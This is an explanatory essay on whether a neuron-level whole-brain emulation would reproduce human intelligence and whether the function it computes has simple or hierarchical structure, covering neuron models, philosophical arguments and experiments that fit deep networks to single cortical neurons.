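# Whole-brain emulation at the neuron level: would it reproduce human intelligence, and would the function it computes have a simple structure?

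## What whole-brain emulation is and what it would have to reproduce

Whole-brain emulation, known in science fiction as "uploading", is the idea of copying a particular brain into a computer. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a software model of its parts and connections, and run the model in the hope that it behaves as the original would have. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap for doing this that grew out of an Oxford workshop held the year before. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and models of worms and flies so far reproduce only some of what those animals do.

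Whole-brain emulation raises two questions. Would a sufficiently accurate simulation, with one unit for each neuron, show human-like intelligence? And would the function it computes have a simple or hierarchical structure, or would it be a mess? Both questions contain words that people use in several senses, so this section defines them first.

### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. Most neurons have branching dendrites, which receive signals from other cells, and a single long fibre, the axon, which carries the neuron's own signal away. At rest, the voltage inside the cell is roughly 70 millivolts lower than outside. When incoming signals raise that voltage past a threshold, protein pores in the membrane (ion channels) open, and the voltage shoots up and falls back in about a millisecond. This pulse is a spike. A cell's spikes are all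 about the same size, but their number and timing vary. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) puts typical average rates in human cortex and hippocampus at 0.5 to 4 spikes a second. Some neurons hardly spike at all. Most of those in the worm *C. elegans* probably signal with smoothly varying voltages instead.

The junction between two neurons is a synapse. A spike arriving there makes the axon release a chemical called a transmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and opens channels in the receiving cell. Some transmitters push that cell towards its threshold (excitation) and others hold it back (inhibition). The effect depends on the receptor as well as the chemical. Glutamate, for example, mostly excites in mammals, while modellers of the fruit fly treat it as inhibitory. Neurons can also join directly through gap junctions, which let current flow between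 them. Neuromodulators such as dopamine, and small protein fragments called neuropeptides, spread beyond single synapses and alter how whole groups of neurons respond, sometimes for hours. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with use, and long-term memory depends on this plasticity.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. To make one, researchers usually preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph each section under an electron microscope and trace every fibre from one image to the next. The resulting map contains very little chemical information, so receptor types, channel densities and the working strength of each synapse mostly have to come from other data.

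The counts that Zanichelli and colleagues collected show how steeply the task grows:

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 5,000 chemical, plus 600 gap junctions | complete, from several animals |
| Fruit fly (adult brain) | about 140,000 | over 50 million | complete |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 523 million detected in one cubic millimetre of cortex | that cubic millimetre, mostly without human checking |
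| Human | about 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion | one cubic millimetre, with about 100 neurons fully checked |

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has more than a thousand times as many as a mouse.

### Copying causes and copying results

In computing, an emulator is a program that reproduces the low-level workings of another machine, so that a game written for an old console can run on a laptop. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains. They distinguish a simulation, which matches outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of detail.

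They put this in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O its output. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

where f is the rule that turns the present state and input into the next state, and g is the rule that gives the output for each state. Take a second system with its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the original if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the original if, on top of that, F is the same rule as f once someone has paired off the two sets of states one to one.

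Read strictly, this standard rules out emulating a brain. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until the copy and the original diverge, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that even a network of three neurons can be chaotic. They therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the original could equally have behaved the way the model does. An emulation of a person would have to produce the kind of thing that person might say, but it would not have to predict what they will say on a given day.

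The difference between simulation and emulation is clearest in situations the training data doesn't cover. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could write convincing new pages in the diarist's style. If asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent an answer, because a diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. An emulation of that brain would either contain a trace of the memory or lack it.

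None of this means emulation is the only route to intelligence. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay on reaching human-scale emulation, compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping. The question about emulation is narrower, namely whether a close enough copy of a human brain would also be intelligent.

### Rungs of success

Sandberg and Bostrom rank success in levels. The lowest levels are a list of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. These are only preparation, and the levels above them are actual emulations.

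A *functional* emulation produces a substantial range of the species' typical basic activity, such as slow-wave sleep or the waking state. A *species-generic* emulation produces the full range of behaviour typical of the species and has its full capacity to learn. An *individual* emulation produces activity characteristic of one particular brain, closer to that brain's than to any other's, and retains most of its memories and skills. A *social role-fit* emulation can fill a particular social role, for example by doing every task in some job. In the limiting case, people who know the original person could not tell the copy's answers from the original's.

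Human-like intelligence requires the species-generic level, which a model could reach without resembling any particular person. The functional level falls far short, since a network might drift between realistic sleeping and waking rhythms without being able to do anything. Copying a given person requires the individual level, which is harder because the details that differ from one brain to the next also have to be right. The social level is hard to rank. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that it is unclear how far success at lower levels would guarantee it, and a system that doesn't emulate a brain at all might still reach it.

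A species-generic emulation must be able to learn. Sandberg and Bostrom describe an emulation whose synapses never changed as corresponding to a severely confused mind, unable to form new long-term memories. Modellers therefore need the rules by which connections change as well as the wiring diagram from the scan.

### Two ways to model a neuron

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. A neuron-level emulation has one model unit for each neuron and one connection for each measured connection, and models nothing smaller individually. This corresponds roughly to their fourth level, the spiking network. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail between the fourth and the sixth, which adds ion channels, membrane currents and the concentrations of chemicals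 inside the cell. So the neuron level is at the coarse end of the range those experts thought plausible.

The staple unit in large simulations at this level is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It reduces the cell to one changing number, the voltage V:

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + R I(t)

When V reaches a threshold θ, the neuron fires a spike and V drops back to a reset value.

dV/dt is the rate at which the voltage changes, and E is the resting voltage. The leak term, −(V − E), makes V fall back toward rest faster the further it has risen. I(t) is the input current at time t, the sum of the contributions of all the synapses. Each contribution is proportional to the synapse's strength, and is positive for excitatory synapses and negative for inhibitory ones. R is the resistance of the membrane, which converts current into voltage. The time constant τ, typically 10 to 20 milliseconds, sets how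 quickly the effect of an input fades.

Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, and the voltage resets to rest after each spike. A steady input with R I equal to 14 millivolts never makes the neuron fire, because the leak balances the input just before the voltage reaches threshold. At 20 millivolts the neuron fires about 36 times a second, and at 30 millivolts about 72 times. A 50% increase in input therefore doubles the firing rate, so even this simplified neuron does more than add up its inputs.

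The integrate-and-fire equation leaves out the cell's shape and the behaviour of its individual ion channels. A compartmental model includes both. The modeller cuts the branching cell into short pieces, each small enough to have nearly the same voltage throughout, gives every piece its own ion channels, and lets current flow between neighbouring pieces. The position of a synapse then affects the cell's response, which it does not in the integrate-and-fire neuron. An input far out on a dendrite reaches the cell body later and weaker than one close by, and several inputs close together on one branch can set off a local spike that none of them would cause alone.

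The extra detail takes a lot of computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a human brain modeled with 10,000 compartments per neuron would have about 10¹⁵ compartments. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments per cell may capture what matters in many situations. Even a model with that few compartments goes below the neuron level.

### The two claims

The first claim is that a model will reach the species-generic rung if it has one unit for each neuron in a human brain, one connection for each measured connection, the right constants, the right rules for changing its connections, and a body and surroundings, real or simulated.

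If a "sufficiently accurate" simulation just means one accurate enough to behave like a brain, the claim that it would do so is true by definition. The claim is informative only if the level of detail is fixed beforehand, because then it could be false. For example, a chemical state inside the cell, or a computation in a single dendrite, might affect behaviour in a way that no model that treats each neuron as a single unit can capture. Whether that happens depends on scale separation, the condition under which one can predict large-scale behaviour without tracking smaller-scale details. The Asimov Press essay's list of minimum ingredients includes not only neurons and their wiring but also certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones.

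The second claim is that the function the brain computes is messy, with no short description and no hierarchical organisation. "Function" here means the mathematical mapping from a brain's present state and inputs to its later states and outputs, given by f and g in the earlier definition. The state includes the strengths of the synapses, so f covers learning and can stay fixed while the person changes.

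Whether a brain can be emulated and whether the function it computes has a simple structure are separate questions. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation requires a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change, but very little understanding of why the whole brain works. They add that modellers need some understanding, if only to know which data are relevant. It could therefore be possible to copy a brain that computes a very complicated function, while poor scans might prevent anyone from copying one that computes a simple function.

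### Hierarchy and simplicity

"Hierarchical" has at least three meanings, and a system can be hierarchical in one of them without the others.

- **Ordered levels.** Signals pass through stages ranked from low to high. An expense claim goes from the employee to a line manager and then to the finance director, and each works on what came up from below.
- **Nested modules.** The whole divides into parts, and those into smaller parts, with weak interaction between parts. A country has regions and the regions have towns, and most people deal mainly with others in their own town. No town needs to rank above another.
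- **Composition of few-input functions.** A complicated function is a chain of functions that each take few inputs. The winner of a knockout tournament depends on all 64 players, yet 63 matches decide it and each match involves only two.

If every official in the expenses office read every claim and every note from the stage below, the levels would still be in order, but the office would have no modules, and each decision would take a great many inputs. The composition sense also needs a limit on the number of steps. Enough two-input steps can compute any function of a fixed number of bits, so composition is a meaningful kind of structure only when the number of steps is small compared with what an arbitrary function of the same inputs would require.

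Simplicity is a different property from all of these. It can be measured by description length, which is the size of something's shortest complete specification. The first million digits of π have a short description because a few lines of code can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. A neatly nested structure can also have a long description. If every town in a country writes its own by-laws, the country's complete laws can fill a library. Perfect play at chess has a short description, consisting of a page of rules and an instruction to search every line to the end, but nobody knows how to carry it out in a manageable number of steps.

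A simple calculation gives an upper limit on the information needed to describe the human brain's wiring. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits. A list of the receiving neuron at each of 100 trillion synapses, sorted by sending neuron, would therefore take up roughly 450 terabytes, or ten times that if the higher estimate of the synapse count is right. The list leaves out synapse strengths and chemistry. Any regularity in the wiring would make the shortest description smaller than the list, possibly by a very large factor.

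## The argument that a faithful simulation would behave like a person

The philosopher David Chalmers has given a short argument that emulating a human brain would produce human-level intelligence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses it as one step towards a larger conclusion, that machines will eventually become far more intelligent than people. By AI he means artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. By emulation he means a simulation of a system's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of its behaviour. The argument runs:

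1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will, before long, be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

A machine, in this sense, is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body appears to be one, and Chalmers thinks the brain is too. His claim doesn't imply that the brain resembles a computer or runs a program. Anyone who denies that the brain is a machine must hold that something other than lawful physical processes affects the neurons, as Descartes did in claiming that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. Chalmers finds little evidence for that view but doesn't consider the matter entirely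 settled.

He gives two reasons for thinking that people will be able to emulate the brain. The first is that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and simulating all of a machine's microscopic processes closely enough amounts to emulating the machine. The second is that science keeps getting better at simulating biological machines and has met no evident limit. The first reason is stronger, but it supports only an emulation that follows every particle, not a model with one unit per neuron.

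Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and dispositions to behave, so the step from emulation to intelligence is close to true by definition. The only imprecise word is "approximate", which has to mean close enough to reach the species-generic level on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale. The argument leaves open what a copy must contain to reach that level, and whether one unit per neuron is enough.

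It is also hard to check whether a simulation is faithful. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a critic faults Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project, a supercomputer simulation of brain tissue, for lacking a well-defined criterion of success. Testing whether observers can tell the simulation from the real thing would work, but only once the two are fairly close. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose using functional tests to choose the level of detail instead of settling it by argument beforehand.

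### Computability and its limits

The claim that a computer could emulate any machine rests on the physical Church–Turing thesis. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that follows a fixed list of simple rules one step at a time. Given enough steps, it can calculate anything an ordinary computer can. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute every function that any physical system can compute. If that is right, and a brain's activity amounts to computing a function, then some program computes the same function. Sandberg and Bostrom call this the basis for brain emulation. Nobody has proved the thesis, and a physical device that computed a function no Turing machine can compute would refute it.

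Even if it's true, it leaves open how long the program would take and how much memory it would need. An extreme case is the proposal that microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells, carry out quantum computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the brain's neurons contain about 10¹⁶ of them. If each held a single quantum bit and all of them worked as one system, an ordinary computer would need 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ bits to emulate it. The observable universe has only about 2 to the power of 266 atoms, so no one could ever run the program, even though the brain would be computable in principle.

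There is little reason to think brains work like this. Estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom collected suggest that quantum states in microtubules and ions decay within 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons signal. Supporters of the quantum proposal answer that some mechanism might protect the states for longer.

J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose deny that any program could match human thought. Lucas's 1961 argument starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent, mechanical set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable by those rules. Lucas argues that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so human minds surpass every machine. Critics usually reply that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about whatever rules govern their own brain.

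Chalmers instead replies that his argument does not require the AI to be a computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that the brain is mechanical, so engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. This reply protects Chalmers's conclusion about AI, but it does not help emulation in the usual sense, which is a program. If Penrose were right, no program would be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore have to assume that brain activity is computable, or at least that any uncomputable part of it makes no functional difference to behaviour. They accept that if attempts at emulation kept failing for no other apparent reason, that would be some evidence against this assumption.

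Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that no computational machine could emulate human thinking, because brains don't work by applying explicit rules to symbols. This objection is much weaker against a simulated network of neurons, because the rules in such a simulation describe how cells respond to input, not how to play chess or hold a conversation. As Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system working below the level of symbols, and a neuron-level model is a system of that kind.

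### Getting from particles to neurons

Computability at best guarantees that some program could simulate the brain, and that program might have to track every atom. A neuron-level model also requires scale separation, which Sandberg and Bostrom illustrate with three systems.

A laser contains enormous numbers of atoms interacting with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but physicists can simulate how its modes (its distinct patterns of light) grow and decay using large-scale quantities alone. Electric currents in a computer fluctuate constantly, but any voltage within one band counts as a 1 and any voltage within another counts as a 0, so an emulator of an old console can work with bits and ignore the currents. Turbulent fluid has no such separation between scales. Large whirls break up into smaller ones, which in turn affect the large ones, so exact large-scale prediction requires simulating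 even the smallest whirls. Engineers instead use formulas fitted to experiments, which give usable averages for familiar flows but can be badly wrong for unfamiliar ones. If the brain also lacks scale separation, a neuron-level model might fail in the same way, behaving well in the conditions its builders had tested and strangely elsewhere.

Neurons resemble computer logic in that a spike is all-or-nothing, and most small fluctuations inside a cell don't change whether it fires. This gives some hope that a simulation could leave out the molecular detail. But engineers design chips specifically so that stray currents can't flip a bit, and brains weren't designed that way. If a molecular effect on behaviour was useful, natural selection would have kept it as readily as any other useful effect.

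Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht (2008), which found that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decisions. This counts against models coarser than the neuron, such as those that treat a whole column of cortex as one unit, but not against models of individual neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom think finer detail might stop mattering at the synapse, where a simple rule could replace the chemistry, or at the level of chemical concentrations, where there would be no need to track single molecules. If detail mattered at every scale, they say, whole-brain emulation would be infeasible.

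A critic in The New Atlantis asks which physical properties of the brain a complete simulation can leave out, and holds that emulation will be achievable only when someone can answer this and related questions. That overstates the difficulty a little. Modellers who don't know whether a property matters can include it, and pay for it in computing power and in measurements. The informal estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom gave in 2008 show how they expected those costs to fall:

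| Feature | Does an emulation need it? | Difficulty of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term changes in synapse strength | very likely | minor |
| Neuromodulators and ion channels still to be discovered | very likely | minor |
| Chemical signals that spread through the fluid between cells | somewhat likely | medium |
| The body's chemical environment | somewhat likely | medium |
| New neurons and the regrowth of branches and synapses | somewhat likely | medium |
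| Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells | possible | minor |
| Electric fields acting on neighbouring cells | possible | medium |
| Quantum computation | very unlikely | profound |

Most of these are missing from the plain integrate-and-fire model. Some would be fairly easy to add to a neuron-level model. Short-term changes in a synapse, for example, usually take one to three extra numbers per synapse. Adding glia would multiply the storage needed by at least ten, but the computing load would grow much less because glia change slowly.

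In *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?*, Klaus Stiefel and Daniel Brooks (2019) describe the nervous system as a hierarchy of parts and wholes. A cell, for example, is made of molecules and is also part of a tissue. They hold that the levels differ in kind and that each calls for its own methods and perspective, which they treat as an obstacle in principle to simulating a whole brain.

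Corry Shores's *Misbehaving Machines* (2011) uses a swarm of gnats to illustrate how emulation is supposed to get round this. A modeller who knows how one gnat flies and reacts to its neighbours can simulate thousands of them, and the motion of the swarm should appear without anyone having described it. For brains, this depends on scale separation at the level that corresponds to the gnats. If it holds there, running the model will also produce the higher-level behaviour. Stiefel and Brooks have a stronger argument about interpreting the result, because a modeller needs a description of swarms to know whether the simulated swarm is right or why it turned left.

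### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that a connectome, a map of the brain's wiring, probably wouldn't be enough to reproduce a mind. The map omits neuromodulators, which can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts and can start or silence an entire circuit. In *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse. Testosterone and cortisol, which reach the brain from glands outside it, affect aggression. Drugs can quickly bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations, probably without changing any connections. Two brains with identical wiring could therefore behave quite differently.

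This is convincing against a copy made from wiring alone. Mandelbaum then poses a dilemma. If the properties that matter lie below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below, emulation needs so much more data that it loses its main attraction, which was seeming achievable with existing methods. If mental life depends instead on the specific biological material, a silicon copy would lack part of that mental life however detailed it was.

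The first half of the dilemma doesn't hold in every case. If a drug makes one class of cell fire slightly more easily, a model can store the drug's concentration in each region as one number and lower the threshold of every cell of that class to match. The modeller has to learn from other data which cells carry the receptor, but the model still has one unit per neuron. It needs detail within the neuron only if the effect can't be summarised that way, for instance because it depends on which branch of the cell the receptors are on.

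The economist Robin Hanson replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that people who discuss emulation have long expected that wiring would not be enough, and have always accepted that more detail means more work and a later date. That is a fair description of Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote in 2008 that modelling all modulatory interactions is probably crucial. They counted over 200 known neuromodulators and expected more. Each needs a quantitative model, so a "minor" change to the software can still require a lot of laboratory work.

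### Chaos, noise and the size of an error

Small inaccuracies might also grow until they spoil an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise. An example with made-up numbers shows how this standard deals with chaos.

Suppose that any small difference between two copies of a network doubles every 10 milliseconds, and that the copies count as diverged once a typical voltage differs by 10 millivolts. A model whose voltages start out wrong by 0.01 millivolts diverges from the original after about 100 milliseconds. Making it a thousand times more accurate adds only another 100 milliseconds, so exact prediction is infeasible. Now suppose that random noise in the real network changes each voltage by about 0.1 millivolts. If the original could be run twice from the same starting state, the two runs would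 diverge after about 66 milliseconds. A model with the same kind of noise would diverge from the original about as quickly, which is the most anyone can reasonably ask of a copy.

A model can meet this standard for every input to a neuron and still get the neuron badly wrong. For example, a neuron might add up 1,000 inputs, each with random noise of 0.05 millivolts, while the model gets each input wrong by 0.01 millivolts, a fifth of the noise. Random contributions largely cancel, so the total noise is only about 1.6 millivolts. If the model's errors are also random in sign, they add up to about 0.3 millivolts, still a fifth of the noise. But if the modeller has left out a mechanism that slightly strengthens every input, the errors all have the same sign and add up to 10 millivolts, which is about six times the noise and most of the way to a typical firing threshold.

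Small errors are harmless when they are independent but dangerous when they share a cause, such as a biological process missing from the model. Modellers have to check the error where the inputs combine and compare it with the noise measured in real cells.

Shores worries that the brain may depend on analog quantities that digital computers can only approximate, and that its randomness may be too wild to copy. The same reasoning resolves the first worry. A voltage range of 100 millivolts stored in 16 binary digits has steps of about 1.5 microvolts, while background noise in recordings from brain tissue is tens of microvolts. Sandberg and Bostrom reply to the second that a program can use a random-number generator, unless the brain's noise conceals some variable that carries information, and nobody has found evidence of one. Shores also concludes that a copy of a particular person would drift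 away from the original over time. This is true, just as the same person would have turned out differently after a different week, but it doesn't affect whether the copy is intelligent.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour, and that nobody can build such a model of a complex system like the human brain and nervous system. If "predicts" means giving the exact course of events, the premise requires more than an emulation needs. A climate model can reproduce the seasons without predicting whether it will rain on a given day in ten years' time.

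Their stronger point is that complex systems keep changing the way they work, so a model that fits past behaviour can fail in new circumstances. This is a serious problem for models fitted to recordings, but less so for a model built from parts, provided the rules for the parts stay fixed while the whole system changes. Physical laws do stay fixed, so the objection is weak against a particle-by-particle emulation. Whether a neuron's rules also stay fixed, once they include learning and neuromodulation, is again the question of scale separation, which general arguments about complexity can't settle.

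### A body and somewhere to live

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that a mind needs a body as well as a brain. A writer in Big Think describes a continuous loop in which the brain moves the eyes, hands and head, those movements change what the senses pick up, and the new input leads to new movement. Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli applied this to the philosophical puzzle of a brain kept alive in a vat and fed false experiences, and concluded that the vat would have to be so elaborate that it amounted to a substitute body. Stephen Downes, summarising their paper, agrees but sees no problem in this, since even the simplest version of the puzzle has some outside mechanism standing in for the body.

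Sandberg and Bostrom's design has a brain emulator, a body simulator that turns nerve signals into movement and sends sensation back, and an environment simulator or a robot body in the real world. They cite research in which people deprived of sensation or movement developed intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days, so a copy without a body might run briefly but would then deteriorate. Learned control of movement also resides partly in the spinal cord, so a brain emulation fitted with somebody else's cord might need the equivalent of months of rehabilitation, during which its simulated body would be more or less paralysed. Including the person's own cord would add comparatively little computation, because it has only about 13.5 million neurons.

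Mandelbaum, a critic of emulation, regards the embodiment objection as a minor roadblock. He argues that it restricts only the surroundings in which the hardware can run, and that supplying inputs, outputs and some objects to handle should be far easier than copying a whole brain. He is probably right about the relative difficulty, though The Transmitter reports that the simulated animal bodies researchers now pair with brain models are still mostly basic skeletons.

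Stiefel and Brooks make a related point that is harder to answer. They write that animal brains process information in ways closely tailored to each animal's ecological niche. A perfect copy of a bat's brain might look stupid in a silent virtual room. If a human emulation behaved oddly, its builders would have to work out whether the fault lay in the brain model, the body or the simulated world. A human's niche also consists largely of other people, who are hard to simulate.

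### Behaving like a person without being one

John Searle and Ned Block accept that a machine might behave intelligently but deny that this would show whether it has a mind. In Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man in a closed room answers questions in Chinese by following instructions for matching shapes. His answers are good, but he understands none of them. In 1981, Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stretch of conversation and looks up the right one.

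Chalmers sets both aside by measuring intelligence through outputs alone because, he argues, systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whatever went on inside them. He also thinks that a system that copies the brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, would have the mind too. Block's machine does not copy that structure, so it is not an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. Whether a true emulation would be conscious is a separate question from how it would behave.

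Mandelbaum disputes that the two are separate. He suggests that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. If a copy of the wiring lacked feelings, it might also lack wants, and then it "will not do anything on [its] own". A billion copied intellects would be no use for solving problems if none of them wanted to start.

Hanson took this to mean that the copies would behave exactly like people but be useless because their beliefs and motives were fake. He replied that employers, teachers and armies have never needed to know whether anyone's motives are real. A commenter under his post, who reported having been a doctoral student of Mandelbaum's, objected that this misrepresents Mandelbaum, who expects a connectome-only copy to act differently. The paper supports the commenter. For example, Mandelbaum asks whether a duplicate would still be you if it were sluggish while you were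 full of energy, a difference anyone could see. The commenter added that Mandelbaum's argument probably still fails.

The objection that a copy without feelings would be idle does not count against emulation in general. Suppose that feelings depend on some biological ingredient missing from the copy. If the ingredient affects which neurons fire and when, the copy is inaccurate, and its builders have to add whatever is missing. If the ingredient has no effect on firing, the copy's neurons send its muscles the same signals that the original's would, so it behaves the same way. The missing ingredient could therefore make the copy idle only if it affected firing, which is the same problem that neuromodulators raise.

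### Building, learning and understanding

Chalmers's argument, supported by the physical Church–Turing thesis, makes a good case that some possible program, given a suitable body and world, would behave as a person does. It doesn't show how to write that program. The rules for how each part behaves include parameters, and Stiefel and Brooks argue that there are too few measurements to set them in large simulations. They point to two tiny systems, the worm's nervous system and the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives a crustacean's stomach. Researchers have studied both for decades and still don't fully understand them, mainly because the parameters vary and change. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) want to model the entire worm, and say that this would require several kinds of experiment on the same animal, as well as data from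 many animals.

A scan of a dead brain also misses the activity that was under way when the person died. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the copy to lose its most recent memories and little else as a result, since people whose brain activity stopped during near-drowning in cold water have recovered with their identity intact.

An emulation with incomplete rules for how the brain changes as it learns would behave like the original for only a limited time. Synapses in adult brains can appear or vanish within hours or days, and dendrites grow and retract branches over months. Sandberg and Bostrom think that an emulation meant to run for only a few days could probably ignore the birth of new neurons, but one meant to form lasting memories could not ignore growth and rewiring. A copy might therefore behave like a person for an afternoon but not for a year, and a short test wouldn't reveal the problem.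 Chalmers notes that past a certain point, improving an emulation just makes it more like the original, not more intelligent.

A working copy of a brain would not by itself explain how the brain works. The neuroscientist Eve Marder says in Nautilus that a model should be a simplified version that reveals general principles. She warns that trying to include everything will force scientists to make up many of the details, and that the result will be as complex as the brain and also wrong. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) defend simulating large networks of neurons, which they think will probably be indispensable for connecting what single cells do with what whole brain systems do. The two positions are compatible if the simulation is accurate. Researchers could stop it, change one synapse and run it again from the same state, which they cannot do with a living brain. They would still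 have to find the general principles, and the argument for emulation does not show that the brain has any simple ones.

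## Experiments on single neurons and small circuits: how much detail matters

The leaky integrate-and-fire model of a neuron leaves out the cell's dendrites and their ion channels. If these affect the cell's output only by raising or lowering a single voltage, a neuron-level model loses little by omitting them. Neuroscientists have tested this by measuring how complicated a model of one neuron must be to produce the same output as the neuron for the same input.

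### A deep network trained to copy one cell

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, started from a compartmental model of a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex. The cell came from layer 5 of a rat's somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, and each dendritic compartment had 12 kinds of ion channel. The researchers fed the model random input spikes, recorded its output, and trained artificial neural networks to predict, for each millisecond, whether the cell would fire and the voltage at its cell body.

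An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up its inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve. Networks with more layers can build more complicated functions, so the number of layers a network needs to imitate a neuron is a rough measure of how complicated the neuron is. Before turning to the pyramidal cell, Beniaguev and colleagues tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. One hidden unit was enough, and its weights decayed exponentially with the age of each input, at a rate that matched the neuron's time constant.

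The pyramidal cell was much harder to fit. A thorough search found no ordinary network that fitted it well. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights at successive moments in time, explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage using seven layers of 128 channels each. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), puts the required depth at five to eight layers and reports that the network also did well on inputs far outside its training data.

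For spikes, the network scored an AUC of 0.991. AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a random millisecond in which the cell fired than to a random millisecond in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Because spikes are rare, even a network with a score this high can predict many false ones. A cell that fires twice a second is silent for 998 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so wrongly predicting a spike in only 0.2% of the silent ones produces about two false spikes a second, as many as the real ones. Some of those false spikes will be real spikes predicted a millisecond or two early or late, which may not matter much.

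Most of the depth came from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor. At an excitatory synapse, AMPA receptors open whenever glutamate arrives, but NMDA receptors also need the local voltage to be raised already. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on activity at neighbouring synapses, and the current through NMDA receptors lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units copied the cell just as well (0.9913). The single unit that had copied the integrate-and-fire neuron still failed, so other mechanisms in the dendrites contribute too.

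Four hidden units were enough to copy a nine-synapse branch of a mouse neuron. One unit responded most when the synapses became active in order from the far end of the branch towards the cell body. A point neuron, which has no branches, responds the same way to those nine inputs in any order, apart from the effect of a little leakage between them.

ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the Hebrew University brain centre where the three researchers worked, gives the size of the copy as 600 to 900 artificial point neurons per cortical neuron. If every neuron in a human brain needed that many, an emulation would have about 50 to 80 trillion units instead of 86 billion. But Beniaguev and colleagues call their result an upper bound, because training might have missed a smaller network that would do equally well.

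### Much smaller copies

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) matched the same simulated cell with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million for the convolutional network. Its model neuron keeps a set of memory values that fade at different speeds. At each time step, a small network with one hidden layer combines the incoming signals with the current memory values and updates them. The convolutional network has no such memory, so it has to recompute the cell's state each time from a long stretch of past input.

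Spieler and colleagues used the shape of the cell to reduce the number of parameters further. They grouped neighbouring synapses into branches and simply added up the inputs on each branch before mixing them. This brought the count down to about 8,000, and one version with 45 branches, 65 inputs per branch and 15 memory values needed only 5,329. Of those, 2,925 are weights on the inputs, and the other 2,400 or so describe everything else about how the cell responds. When they scrambled which synapses were neighbours, the fit got worse.

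Simplification had limits, because accurate copies needed between 10 and 20 memory values, and removing the hidden layer that mixes the inputs greatly reduced performance.

This counts against the integrate-and-fire neuron but is fairly encouraging for neuron-level emulation. A single unit can apparently stand in for a complicated cell if it has about 15 variables that change over time, instead of one, and combines its inputs nonlinearly. The branch version stretches the definition of "neuron-level" a little, but the extra information it needs, which branch each synapse sits on, is visible in the electron-microscope images used to build connectomes.

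The 2,400 numbers would be hard to get for a living neuron. Spieler and colleagues could generate as much training data as they liked because their cell was a simulation and they controlled all 1,278 of its input channels. Doing the same for a living neuron would mean stimulating more than a thousand synapses separately while recording the output.

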